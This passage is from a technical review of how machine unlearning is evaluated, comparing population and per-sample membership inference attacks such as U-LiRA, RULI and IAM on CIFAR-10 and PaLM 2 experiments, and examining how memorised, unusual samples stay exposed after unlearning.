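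Hayes and colleagues found that some kinds of text are unlearned much faster than others. They fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, until it had memorised 100 random strings and 100 invented pieces of personal information, and then unlearned each group separately. After two passes, the losses on the random strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen them. The losses kept rising, and by the tenth pass an attack identified the strings as easily as before unlearning. Losses on the personal information changed so slowly that the attack was still right nearly 80% of the time after ten passes. Stopping when the strings were hardest to identify would therefore have left the model's memory of the personal information almost unchanged.

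The paper labels the random-string run as fine-tuning on retained data alone. If that label is right, fine-tuning can also over-remove, perhaps because further training on ordinary prose keeps lowering the probability the model assigns to random strings.

Controlling the average forget-set loss more strictly doesn't solve the problem. Cheng, Li and colleagues found this by accident in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026). They first raised the loss on the forget set, then tried to restore accuracy on similar retained samples. In the second stage, they removed the part of each training step that would have changed the average forget-set loss. The average stayed level, but accuracy on the forget set climbed steadily. Training on the similar retained samples had pulled the loss on some forgotten samples down to almost zero, while the loss on others had risen enough to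 keep the average level.

Cheng and colleagues wanted the model to do as badly as possible on the forget set, so they counted only low losses as failures. If the goal is to match retraining, high losses could be failures too. Their remedy was a penalty that keeps the whole distribution of losses close to its earlier shape. The penalty sorts the losses before comparing them, so it wouldn't change if Anna's and Ben's photographs swapped losses. A per-sample attack could still distinguish both photographs from unseen ones.

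Uneven deletion requests make these differences larger. Yu and colleagues argue that a person who closes a shopping account, for example, deletes data concentrated in a few categories. They imitated this using forget sets that covered 30% of CIFAR-100 and had many pictures from some classes and few from others. As the imbalance grew, SalUn went from over-removing the common classes to under-removing them, and its errors were largest on the rare classes. Yu and colleagues describe these largest errors as under-forgetting in one passage but as over-forgetting in their summary, so the direction is unclear. The experiment compared accuracy by groups of classes, so its result doesn't apply to single samples, which the definition covers.

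### The order of the data changes who is exposed

Even a method with a good stopping point for each sample would be affected by randomness in training, such as the order of the small batches in which networks process their data. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of batch order for one CIFAR-10 picture. They trained 100 models on the picture and then unlearned it with SCRUB, and they trained another 100 without the picture. Batch order was the only source of randomness.

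They then ran U-LiRA, their per-sample attack, which estimates the probability that a model was once trained on the picture. Perfect unlearning would give 50%. The average was above 90% for models that had unlearned the picture and close to zero for those that had never been trained on it. Yet for 20 of the 100 unlearned models the estimate was below 60%, and for ten of them the attack wrongly concluded that the picture had never been in the training data. A person's photograph could therefore be easy to recognise in one release of a model and hidden in another only because the shuffling differed.

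The experimenters repeated the measurement for all 5,000 training pictures of the class. Most had an average above 50%, and for many the estimates varied widely from model to model. Hayes and colleagues present this variance as one reason unlearning fails. For the single picture, it seems to better explain why the attack sometimes fails, because the outputs of the two groups of models were well separated on average and the shuffling produced the exceptions. Testing one unlearned model therefore gives little indication of what the method will do to the same sample the next time it is run.

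Randomness also means that the loss on a given sample varies from one retrained model to another. For example, the losses of retrained models on Anna's photograph might be spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.4, while an unlearning method always produces a loss between 0.79 and 0.81. Both average 0.8, but fewer than 2% of retrained models fall into the narrow band. An attacker who knows the method can therefore guess "forgotten" whenever the loss is in that band, and will rarely be wrong. To leave no trace in the loss, a method has to reproduce the spread as well as the average.

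### Why stopping each sample separately failed

The obvious response to different speeds is to give every sample its own stopping point. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the 100 random strings. They first calculated the average log probability that models never trained on the strings gave to each one. During unlearning, a string entered a batch only while its log probability was still above that level. They ended the run once more than half the strings had dropped out, since continuing would have made most of them trivial to recognise. (The text describes the method as gradient ascent and a figure caption as fine-tuning. Only ascent fits a procedure that leaves forgotten strings out of batches.)

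The attempt failed even though it used the retrained level for every string, which no real developer would have. Many strings kept losing probability after they had dropped out, and at the end the attack was right more than 75% of the time. That was lower than without the rule but still far above the 50% of random guessing.

An ascent step on string $a$ changes the weights by $\eta\nabla L_a$, so it changes the loss on string $b$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_a$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on $b$ drifts upward even though $b$ is no longer in any batch. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was probably learning to give any random string a high loss, which would align the gradients. They observed the drift but didn't test this explanation. Photographs of different people have less in common than strings of random characters do, so the drift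 might be weaker in an image classifier.

The rule also could not correct overshooting. It stopped pushing a string once the string had reached its level, but did not bring it back if it drifted past. Georgiev and colleagues instead trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and those of a retrained model, on the forget set and part of the retain set. This objective penalises a loss that is too high as well as one that is too low, so later steps can correct either. On CIFAR-10, overshooting was frequent with SCRUB but rare with this objective, although pictures still approached their targets at different speeds.

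This is the strongest evidence that missing targets cause much of the over-removal, because supplying the targets eliminated most of it. It doesn't explain why Hayes and colleagues failed, since they also supplied targets. Their objective didn't correct for overshooting, and they used near-interchangeable strings in a language model rather than pictures. No experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

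## What do attacks fitted to each sample find?

Unlearning can leave some forgotten samples with a loss that is too low and others with a loss that is too high. Population attacks, which apply one rule to all samples, tend to miss these errors because they partly cancel out. Most unlearning papers have still relied on population attacks, which need only one unlearned model and very little computation.

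### The usual population attacks

The most common attack uses only each sample's loss. The evaluator takes equal numbers of forgotten and test samples and trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on half of each group to tell from a sample's loss whether it is forgotten or unseen. They then measure its accuracy on the other halves. Kurmanji and colleagues call this the "Basic MIA" (for membership inference attack) and admit that it is far from the best attacks security researchers use. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Gone but Not Forgotten* and found that papers reported such results almost exclusively as accuracy or recall, which are both averages.

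Another population attack trains a classifier on retained and test samples. Many papers use "MIA efficacy" to mean the share of forgotten samples that this classifier labels "not training data".

As with the other usual scores, the target is the retrained model's value, not the maximum. When Jia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored only 13.12% and fine-tuning scored 14.97%. Fine-tuning's higher score doesn't mean it removed the pictures more thoroughly, because the retrained model had never trained on them. A method that cut the model's confidence to 10% on every deleted picture could score 100% and still leave all those pictures easy to recognise.

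Jia and colleagues set that target, but they also write that a higher value implies the model holds less information about the forget set, and some later papers have interpreted the score that way. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, treats a higher value as stronger privacy protection. That interpretation is harmless if the forget set is an entire class, where the retrained model scores 100%, or if the developer, like Cheng and colleagues, wants the worst possible performance on the forget set, but for an ordinary deletion request it rewards over-removal.

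The score can also be unstable. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) tried a version that uses only whether the model's label is right, and found that adding or removing a few samples could push the result to 0 or 1. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the model correctly labels all 1,000 retained pictures and 90% of the test pictures. With 1,000 test pictures, it gets 1,000 retained and 900 test pictures right, so the classifier learns that a right label means "training data". With 1,200 test pictures, the numbers are 1,000 and 1,080, so the classifier learns the opposite and labels every picture "not training data". If the model gets 90% of the forget set right, the score jumps from 10% to 100% with no change to the model.

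A score that matches the retrained model's proves little, even if it is stable, because it compares the two models on a single event. Matching accuracy proves little for the same reason. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the best version of ℓ1-sparse unlearning scored 12.71%, within 0.41 points of the retrained model's score. A per-sample attack later found a leak in ℓ1-sparse unlearning, though in a different experiment.

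### How U-LiRA works

That attack, U-LiRA, adapts the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues designed for ordinary trained models in 2022. Kurmanji and colleagues made the first adaptation to unlearning that they knew of, and Hayes and colleagues developed U-LiRA along similar lines. To test whether a model has forgotten Anna's photograph, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

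1. They train a group of shadow models on data that includes the photograph, then unlearn it from each one.
2. They train another group of shadow models without the photograph.
3. They ask every shadow model for $p$, the probability it assigns to the photograph's correct label, and convert it to a logit, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. They fit a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the logits of each group. This gives a mean and standard deviation $\mu_f, \sigma_f$ for "forgotten" and $\mu_u, \sigma_u$ for "unseen".
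5. They obtain the logit $o$ of the model under attack and calculate

$$P(\text{forgotten}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $o$. If the result is above 50%, the attack's answer is "forgotten".

The logit spreads out probabilities near 1, so confidences of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% become about 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. Suppose the "forgotten" curve for Anna's photograph has a mean of 8, the "unseen" curve has a mean of 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack gives a logit of 7.5, the "forgotten" curve is about 2.7 times as high at that point, so the estimated probability that the photograph was forgotten rather than unseen is 73%.

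By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comparing the two likelihoods identifies at least as many forgotten samples as any other test at the same false positive rate, provided that the evaluator knows both distributions exactly. U-LiRA only approximates them. It uses a limited number of shadow models, measures one output rather than all the model's weights, and assumes that the logits follow bell curves.

The last assumption, that the logits follow bell curves, can make the attack too weak, so a low U-LiRA score does not prove privacy either. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the logits of forgotten samples formed two humps whose overall mean and spread nearly matched those of the unseen samples. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. When they replaced the bell curves with kernel density estimates, which follow the data without assuming a particular shape, the attack's accuracy rose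 to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 picture with a lopsided distribution, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

### Why a shared threshold misses so much

An invented example shows how much difference fitting the rule to each sample can make. Suppose an evaluator tests equal numbers of forgotten and unseen pictures. Some pictures are much easier to classify than others, so their average logits across models vary with a standard deviation of 5. For any one picture, the logit varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 1. After unlearning, the logit of every forgotten picture is still 2 higher than if the model had never seen it.

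A per-sample attack places a separate threshold for each picture, halfway between its "unseen" and "forgotten" averages. Each average is then one standard deviation from the threshold, so the attack is right with probability

$$\Phi(1) \approx 84\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A population attack has to use the same threshold for all pictures, and across pictures the logits have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+1^2} \approx 5.1$. Its accuracy is

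$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{5.1}\right) \approx 58\%.$$

Suppose Anna's photograph has an average logit of 6 when unseen and 8 when forgotten, while Ben's, which is harder to classify, averages 0 when unseen and 2 when forgotten. With a shared threshold of 4, the population attack will nearly always call Anna's photograph forgotten and Ben's unseen, whether or not the model ever trained on them, because the threshold mostly separates easy photographs from hard ones.

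The gap between the shared-threshold and per-sample attacks widens if unlearning raises the logits of half the forgotten pictures by 2 and lowers those of the other half by 2. The best shared threshold is then right only about 51% of the time. Adding a second threshold, to flag both unusually high and low logits, raises this to about 52%. The per-sample attack is still right 84% of the time, because it accounts for the direction in which each picture's logit moved.

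The difference is also large at low false positive rates. In the original version, with every logit shifted upwards, the per-sample attack has a true positive rate of about 37% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 2.7% for the shared threshold. These figures depend on how much the average logit varies between pictures. If it were the same for every picture, the two attacks would be equally good.

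### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Following the recipe separately for each of 5,000 pictures, with 128 models of each kind, would take 640,000 unlearning runs and twice as many training runs. Georgiev and colleagues call this infeasible in most cases. They describe the shortcut that Hayes and colleagues took, which was to use each model for many pictures at once.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so on average 128 networks had seen any given picture. From each network they unlearned 40 different random forget sets, starting from the original network each time. Each set contained 200 pictures from the same class, a setting they chose because Kurmanji and colleagues had found it the hardest for attackers. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method, half of which they used as shadow models and half as targets.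 After discarding failed runs, they had, for each of the class's 5,000 pictures, 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never trained on it.

The shortcut also avoids a weakness of the procedure as written, which takes the "unseen" curve from retrained models. In the experiment, both curves come from models that had been through unlearning, so a difference between them reflects whether the models had trained on the picture.

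For comparison, Hayes and colleagues used the strongest population attack they tried, which came from Kurmanji and colleagues. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because its classifier learned from the attacked model's own outputs on pictures labelled as forgotten or unseen, whereas U-LiRA learned only from other models.

U-LiRA still did better against nearly every method. The accuracies differ between two versions of the paper, however. The earlier version by Hayes and colleagues gives higher figures than the revised one:

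| Version | Both attacks, before unlearning | Population attack, after SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse | U-LiRA, after SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | over 85% | under 60% | over 70% |
| Revised | over 78% | under 55% | at most about 65% |

The last figure is calculated from the revised version, which reports that U-LiRA's margin over random guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. Since the population attack's margin was under 5 points, U-LiRA's can't be more than about 15. The conclusion still holds after the revision, but the leak looks smaller than readers would expect from the widely repeated 70%.

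According to the revision, Hayes and colleagues used 128 of the original networks as shadow models for the comparison before unlearning and attacked only the other 128. All 40 copies of a network are identical before unlearning, so an attacker would otherwise have had the unfair advantage of training on exact copies of the target.

Before unlearning, the population attack did about as well as U-LiRA. This is plausible because the networks were heavily overfitted. They reached only 73% accuracy on test pictures, since each had trained on half the data and without data augmentation (random shifts, flips and similar changes to the training pictures). An overfitted network is so much more confident on its training pictures than on others that even a crude threshold can separate the two. Unlearning narrows this gap in confidence, and the remaining gap is easier to detect with an attack fitted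 to each picture. Because of the overfitting, these attack accuracies may not carry over to better-trained networks.

### Who became more exposed

Average accuracy doesn't show whose privacy improved. For each of the 5,000 pictures, Hayes and colleagues took 100 models that had undergone unlearning to remove it. They compared U-LiRA's estimates, before and after unlearning, of how likely the picture was to be training data.

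CF-k, which fine-tunes only the last layers of the network on the retain set, barely changed the estimates for most pictures, at least with the settings Hayes and colleagues tested. Most of the other methods lowered the estimate for a large share of the pictures, with SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse helping the most, but every method raised it for some. When the researchers repeated the SCRUB test on two other classes, it again reduced the risk overall, yet each class still contained pictures with an average estimate far above the ideal 50%. For people whose photographs are among these, the deletion request has worked poorly or even made the photographs easier to recognise as training data.

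Unlearning can also affect people who never asked for a deletion. U-LiRA's confidence that a picture was training data rose for many of the retained pictures after SCRUB, NegGrad+, CF-k or ℓ1-sparse unlearning. NegGrad+ raised it for the most retained pictures, nearly 70%. In the earlier version of the paper, it rose for over half of them with SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that overfitting is the cause, because these methods train further on the retain set. This explanation fits the results but leaves open how much of the harm comes from unlearning itself. Training the original model for a few more passes, without deleting anything, might expose the same pictures.

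They also tested an attacker who has to decide whether a picture is forgotten, retained or unseen. The attack's accuracy didn't fall, even though a third possible answer leaves more room for mistakes. Using SCRUB to remove 200 pictures had made the retained ones easier to tell apart from the other two groups, so most errors were confusions between forgotten and unseen pictures.

### Is such an attacker realistic?

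To run U-LiRA, an attacker has to know how the developer trained the model and which unlearning method they used, and needs similar data to train shadow models. Hayes and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy is a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as possible to the best attack anyone could mount. Developers of unlearning methods rarely specify which attackers they want to defend against, so an evaluator has little reason to assume a weak one. Grimes and colleagues add that without a strict guarantee, people care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves, not the average.

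*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates attacks for evaluating a method from attacks that demonstrate a practical threat. Evaluators typically assume a powerful attacker, often one who can inspect the model's weights, while the paper studies attackers who can only query the model. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because U-LiRA's accuracy shows that the model's outputs contain information about a deleted sample, but not that a stranger with realistic means could extract it.

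The objection does not favour the common population attack either, because that attack is unrealistic for a different reason. To train its classifier, the attacker needs a list of samples that the developer has deleted from the model under attack. An outsider would rarely have such a list, and U-LiRA does not need one. Both attacks would fail a test of realism, but U-LiRA would still give the tighter estimate of what the model leaks.

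### Can evaluators avoid the cost?

The more serious problem is the amount of computation. Grimes and colleagues calculate that the earlier adaptation of LiRA by Kurmanji and colleagues took 256 shadow models and 10,000 unlearning runs on each, or more than 2.5 million runs per method. Hayes and colleagues needed 10,240 runs, with 40 forget sets for each original model. Georgiev and colleagues kept the 40 forget sets but used only 50 original models, which makes 2,000 runs. This is manageable for small image classifiers. Hayes and colleagues could run U-LiRA on a large language model only because they had added the forgotten texts in a short fine-tuning stage, which took little computation to repeat. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses U-LiRA and describes it as the strongest per-sample benchmark for unlearning so far.

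An evaluator who only wants to know which of two methods is better might not need an attack fitted to each sample. Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack, which takes less compute, ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. Grimes and colleagues caution that methods that withstand the basic attack don't necessarily withstand stronger ones. Both findings can hold, since a method can rank first under both attacks and still leak information about the forgotten samples.

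Population and per-sample attacks can rank methods differently. In the invented example, suppose one method raises every forgotten picture's logit by 1, while another raises half by 2 and lowers half by 2. The population attack scores about 54% against the first method and 51% against the second, so the second looks safer. A per-sample attack scores 69% and 84%, which reverses the order. Population attacks are most likely to be misleading about methods that remove too much of some samples' influence and too little of others'.

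Grimes and colleagues propose an "offline" form of LiRA that reduces computation by using only one unlearning run and no new shadow models for each sample. They describe it as weaker than the full attack but much stronger than logistic regression on losses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, object that offline attacks often misclassify unseen samples as training data when those samples are easy to predict. They also argue that even the full attacks are designed to classify a sample as either in or out of the training data, whereas approximate unlearning may remove only part of its influence.

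Their alternative, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), needs just one shadow model that never saw the sample. The original model, which the developer already has, shows how a model responds after training on the sample. IAM marks out evenly spaced levels between the two responses (100 steps in their experiments) and locates the unlearned model's response among them. For each level $i$, it estimates the probability $q_i$ that the unlearned model's response is higher than a typical response at that level. With $m$ steps, the score is a weighted average,

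$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\,q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}.$$

A score near 0 means the model responds to the sample as if it had never trained on it, and a score near 1 means it responds like the original model.

To estimate $q_i$, IAM also needs a measure of how much responses vary between models, which a single shadow model can't provide. Wang and colleagues substitute the variation between samples within one model. They justify this by proving that both quantities have the same upper bound, but that doesn't make them equal. In the invented example the two standard deviations are 1 and 5, and confusing them is what weakens a population attack. The substitution weakens IAM less because IAM still centres its scale on each sample's own responses.

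Wang and colleagues retrained networks without 500 random samples and tested how well various measures, each limited to one shadow model, could separate the removed samples from the retained ones. On CIFAR-10, IAM had an AUC of 0.671, compared with 0.634 for LiRA and 0.641 for RMIA, an attack designed to work with few shadow models. On CIFAR-100, the AUCs were 0.909 for IAM, 0.879 for LiRA and 0.874 for RMIA. When the shadow model came from a related dataset, IAM's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, to 0.648.

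To test partial removal, the researchers needed models that the data had influenced to a known degree. They took ten shadow models that had not trained on the original model's data, trained them on that data, and saved 20 versions of each during training. The tenth version, for example, counted as half influenced. IAM's scores had a rank correlation with these degrees of influence of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. LiRA's scores had correlations of 0.25 and 0.64. The CIFAR-10 result is modest, and the test assumes that a half-unlearned model resembles a half-trained one, which it may not.

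These tests also check whether a measure can distinguish removed samples from retained ones, while U-LiRA is designed to distinguish forgotten samples from unseen ones. The difference matters most for over-removal. IAM's scale ends at the response of a model that never saw the sample. If unlearning pushes the model's confidence in Anna's photograph far below that level, IAM gives a score near 0, which counts as complete unlearning, but U-LiRA would easily recognise the photograph as forgotten. IAM can therefore check for under-removal with little computation, but an evaluator who relied on it alone could approve a method that had made the deleted photographs easy to recognise as forgotten.

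## Which samples stay easiest to recognise?

Deleting a training photograph changes little if the network would label it correctly without having trained on it. This is usually true of an ordinary horse picture in CIFAR-10, because the training data contains thousands of other horses. But a network may label a picture of a boat on dry land correctly only if it trained on that picture. Researchers say the network has memorised such a sample.

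### Random forget sets contain few memorised samples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a sample $x$ with label $y$ as the difference that training on it makes to accuracy. If $h$ is the trained model, then

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[h(x)=y \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[h(x)=y \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training. If all models trained on the boat label it correctly, but only 15% of models trained without it do, the score is 0.85. If the figures for the horse are 100% and 98%, its score is 0.02.

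The memorisation score also measures a privacy risk. If the developer leaves the original model unchanged, the gap attack, which uses only whether the model's predicted label is right, has an advantage of 85 percentage points on the boat, exactly the boat's memorisation score, and 2 points on the horse. An attack that uses confidence may do better, so a low score doesn't prove that a sample is safe.

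Feldman argues that accurate models have to memorise some samples, because most datasets have a "long tail" of rare kinds of sample. If the training data contains only one picture of a boat on land, the other pictures don't help the network to label it. Memorising it will help the network to label any similar pictures that appear later. One example isn't enough to determine whether it belongs to a rare kind that will appear again or is a one-off or a labelling error, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise all such examples.

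Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that measuring memorisation directly, by leaving out each of 50,000 samples in turn, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that had seen a given sample with those that hadn't. About 32% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Memorisation played a much smaller role in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

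Attacks on ordinary trained models show a similar imbalance. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 models to measure the risk to each CIFAR-10 picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack identified 99.9% of the models that had trained on the most vulnerable picture, but only 4% of training pictures across the whole dataset. The most vulnerable pictures were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (an aeroplane without wings).

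Yu and colleagues note that most evaluations of unlearning draw the forget set at random. Naderloui and colleagues classed only 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 2.5%, as highly memorised. A random forget set of 200 would contain about five of them. Even if an attack recognised all five, they would add only 2.5 percentage points to its true positive rate.

### How RULI chooses and tests its samples

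At USENIX Security in August 2025, Naderloui and colleagues presented RULI, an evaluation framework that attacks samples chosen for their vulnerability. To find these samples, they trained 256 shadow models and ran the LiRA attack against an ordinary model. The "vulnerable" samples are the 627 that LiRA could still identify at a false positive rate of 0.01%. For "protected" samples, LiRA did little better than chance.

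RULI then trains 90 further shadow models and runs the unlearning method on each. Each tested sample stays in the training data for 30 models, is included and then unlearned for another 30, and is never included for the remaining 30. RULI records the logit of the correct label before and after unlearning and fits a curve to each group by kernel density estimation.

Suppose the model under test gives Anna's photograph a logit $o$. Let $q_u(o)$ be the height at that point of the curve for models that trained on the photograph and unlearned it. Let $q_h(o)$ be the height for models that never saw the photograph but unlearned other samples, and $q_r(o)$ the height for models that never saw it and unlearned nothing. RULI calculates two ratios:

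$$\Lambda = \frac{q_u(o)}{q_h(o)}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{q_u(o)}{q_r(o)}.$$

The first tests privacy leakage and the second tests efficacy. The efficacy test uses outputs on forgotten samples from the unlearned model and outputs on unseen samples from a model that has not been through unlearning.

U-LiRA's written procedure uses $q_r$ for the privacy test, which can hide a leak if unlearning also shifts the outputs on unseen samples. Suppose Anna's photograph has an average logit of 6 in retrained models, and unlearning other people's pictures lowers this to 5. If a model that has unlearned Anna's photograph also gives it about 6, the logit matches retraining, so U-LiRA reports no leak. But an outsider who knows that the unlearned model gives such photographs 5 when it never trained on them could recognise Anna's as training data.

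Naderloui and colleagues checked whether such shifts occur by comparing $q_h$ with $q_r$ for 12 random pictures from one CIFAR-10 class. The curves differed for every picture after unlearning with ℓ1-sparse, GA+ and NegGrad+, but were similar after full retraining. The sample is small, and Hayes and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment avoided the problem.

### The same accuracy gap, very different leaks

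The researchers tuned each unlearning method so that its three usual accuracies matched those from retraining as closely as they could. They then attacked ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned either random CIFAR-10 images or a mixture of vulnerable and protected ones. For the mixture, the table gives the true positive rate for only the vulnerable images.

| Method | Random: accuracy gap (points) | Random: TPR at 1% FPR (%) | Mixture: accuracy gap (points) | Vulnerable pictures: TPR at 1% FPR (%) |
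|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 8.53 |
| GA+ | 10.5 | 7 | 7.75 | 22.75 |
| NegGrad+ | 2 | 4 | 15.5 | 18.48 |

On the mixture, GA+ and SCRUB have almost the same accuracy gap, but the attack identifies 22.75% of the vulnerable pictures after GA+ and 8.53% after SCRUB. GA+ has a smaller gap on the mixture than on random pictures, even though the attack identifies the vulnerable pictures at over three times the rate of the random ones. It identifies between 0% and 1.6% of the protected pictures in the same forget sets.

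These figures come from single runs with about 200 forgotten and 200 unseen pictures per test, so a false positive rate of 1% means about two unseen pictures were wrongly flagged. The 14-point difference between GA+ and SCRUB is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their four-point difference on random pictures is less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

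A second experiment, averaged over ten runs, separates the effect of choosing vulnerable pictures from the effect of using a new attack. Against SCRUB, the researchers' own version of U-LiRA identified 1.13% of random pictures from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable pictures. RULI, the new attack, identified 1.7% and 11.8%. Choosing vulnerable pictures raised the rate about sevenfold under either attack, while switching attacks raised it much less. Against ℓ1-sparse, no combination of attack and pictures exceeded 1.6%.

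For ℓ1-sparse, RULI's efficacy test correctly identified whether an output came from unlearning or from a model that had never trained on the sample 81.1% of the time, while its privacy attack on the same vulnerable pictures was right only 54.4% of the time. ℓ1-sparse made the deleted pictures fairly hard to recognise, but it didn't make the model behave like a retrained one. For SCRUB, the two figures were close, at 67.4% and 65.5%.

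### Unlearning also damages unusual samples that should stay

Some vulnerable pictures remained in the retain set, and a retrained model would still have memorised them. Naderloui and colleagues measured how well the unlearned networks remembered them. The CIFAR-10 results, as percentages, were:

| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on retained vulnerable pictures |
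|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 59.50 | 99.79 | 90.71 | 96.19 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 57.50 | 94.84 | 88.36 | 45.10 |
| SCRUB | 65.00 | 97.58 | 89.63 | 70.10 |
| GA+ | 66.60 | 94.42 | 84.24 | 62.50 |
| NegGrad+ | 81.00 | 96.93 | 85.74 | 80.96 |

The retrained model gets only 59.5% of this forget set right because the set includes many pictures that a model can label correctly only by memorising them. Its test accuracy is about 31 points higher, so test accuracy would again be a poor target.

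The unlearned models average 64.67% accuracy on the retained vulnerable pictures, against 96.19% for retraining. This loss barely changes overall retain accuracy. If such pictures made up 2.5% of the retain set, it would lower that accuracy by only 0.8 points. People with unusual photographs who never asked for a deletion may find the model no longer works for them. On CIFAR-100 the average was 80.3%, against 99% for retraining, though GA+ lost no accuracy on that dataset.

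Some unlearned models score much higher than the retrained models on the forget set, although Naderloui and colleagues describe the three usual accuracies as comparable. NegGrad+ scores 21.5 points higher than the retrained model on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the four methods score between 51% and 67%, compared with 35.75% for the retrained model. An evaluator could therefore detect part of the leak from vulnerable samples by checking accuracy alone, provided the forget set contained enough of them.

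### Does averaging over batches protect the wrong samples?

For SCRUB and GA+, the attack identified more vulnerable pictures when the forget set also contained protected ones. When the networks unlearned vulnerable pictures alone, the rates were 5% and 6%. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that batches are responsible. Each forgetting step in these methods follows the average gradient over a batch of $B$ samples,

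$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L_i.$$

If half of the pictures in a batch are of ordinary horses, half of the terms in the average come from pictures that need hardly any unlearning. The step may then be too weak to unlearn the picture of a boat on land, or it may point in the wrong direction.

This is a conjecture, and the researchers left a proper investigation to later work. They ran one check, sorting the forget set by memorisation so that each batch contained similar samples. Attack accuracy against SCRUB fell to 61% and the true positive rate to 3%.

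*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) split a CIFAR-10 forget set into three groups by memorisation and unlearned one group after another. It scored the result from 0 to 1 by how closely accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets matched that of a retrained model. The unlearning method NegGrad+ scored 0.802 when it unlearned the whole forget set at once, 0.879 with the three memorisation groups and 0.632 with three random groups. The benefit therefore came from grouping samples with similar memorisation, not from unlearning in smaller portions.

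Other results fit the conjecture less well. When Naderloui and colleagues used NegGrad+, it leaked slightly more after unlearning vulnerable pictures alone (21%) than after unlearning a mixture of vulnerable and protected ones (18.48%), although its accuracy gap of 43.5 points in the first case suggests poor tuning. They also tested SCRUB on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, with pictures from the TinyImageNet dataset, and found rates of 11.7% for vulnerable pictures alone and 10.9% for a mixture with random ones.

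Another explanation is that the researchers chose settings by average accuracy. In a mixed forget set, errors on protected pictures can offset opposite errors on vulnerable ones. The benefit of grouping may also come partly from unlearning the groups in sequence, which is unrelated to averaging within a batch. Zhao and colleagues found that when SalUn removed too much from the least memorised group, later steps undid the damage.

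### Some methods expose ordinary samples

Some unlearning methods can do worse on the least memorised samples than on the most memorised ones. Zhao and colleagues also unlearned the 3,000 least memorised pictures as a separate forget set. Leaving the original model unchanged came close to retraining, but SalUn and random relabelling did badly because they pushed forget-set accuracy below the retrained model's. Both did better on the most memorised pictures, which a retrained model often gets wrong anyway.

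Relabelling may therefore make ordinary samples easy to recognise. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. An attack based on RULI, run against random CIFAR-10 forget sets, was right 92.38% of the time after SalUn, even though SalUn's forget-set accuracy was within 1.7 points of the retrained model's. A per-sample attack that ignored unlearning and looked only for signs of ordinary training data was right 51.87% of the time. The researchers didn't sort their results by memorisation, so the results don't show which pictures were most exposed.

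The same attack was right 68.67% of the time after SCRUB, whereas Naderloui and colleagues had measured only 51.75% on random pictures. The two teams tuned SCRUB separately, and Xiao and colleagues report the accuracy at the best threshold. In one of Naderloui and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, running one fewer unlearning step raised the true positive rate to 24.5%. A low score on random samples may therefore reflect one careful choice of settings more than the method itself.

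This also exposes a weakness in how RULI picks its targets. RULI selects samples that are vulnerable before any unlearning, so if a method such as SalUn makes a typical picture of a horse stand out, RULI's list won't include it.

### Is it fair to test chosen samples?

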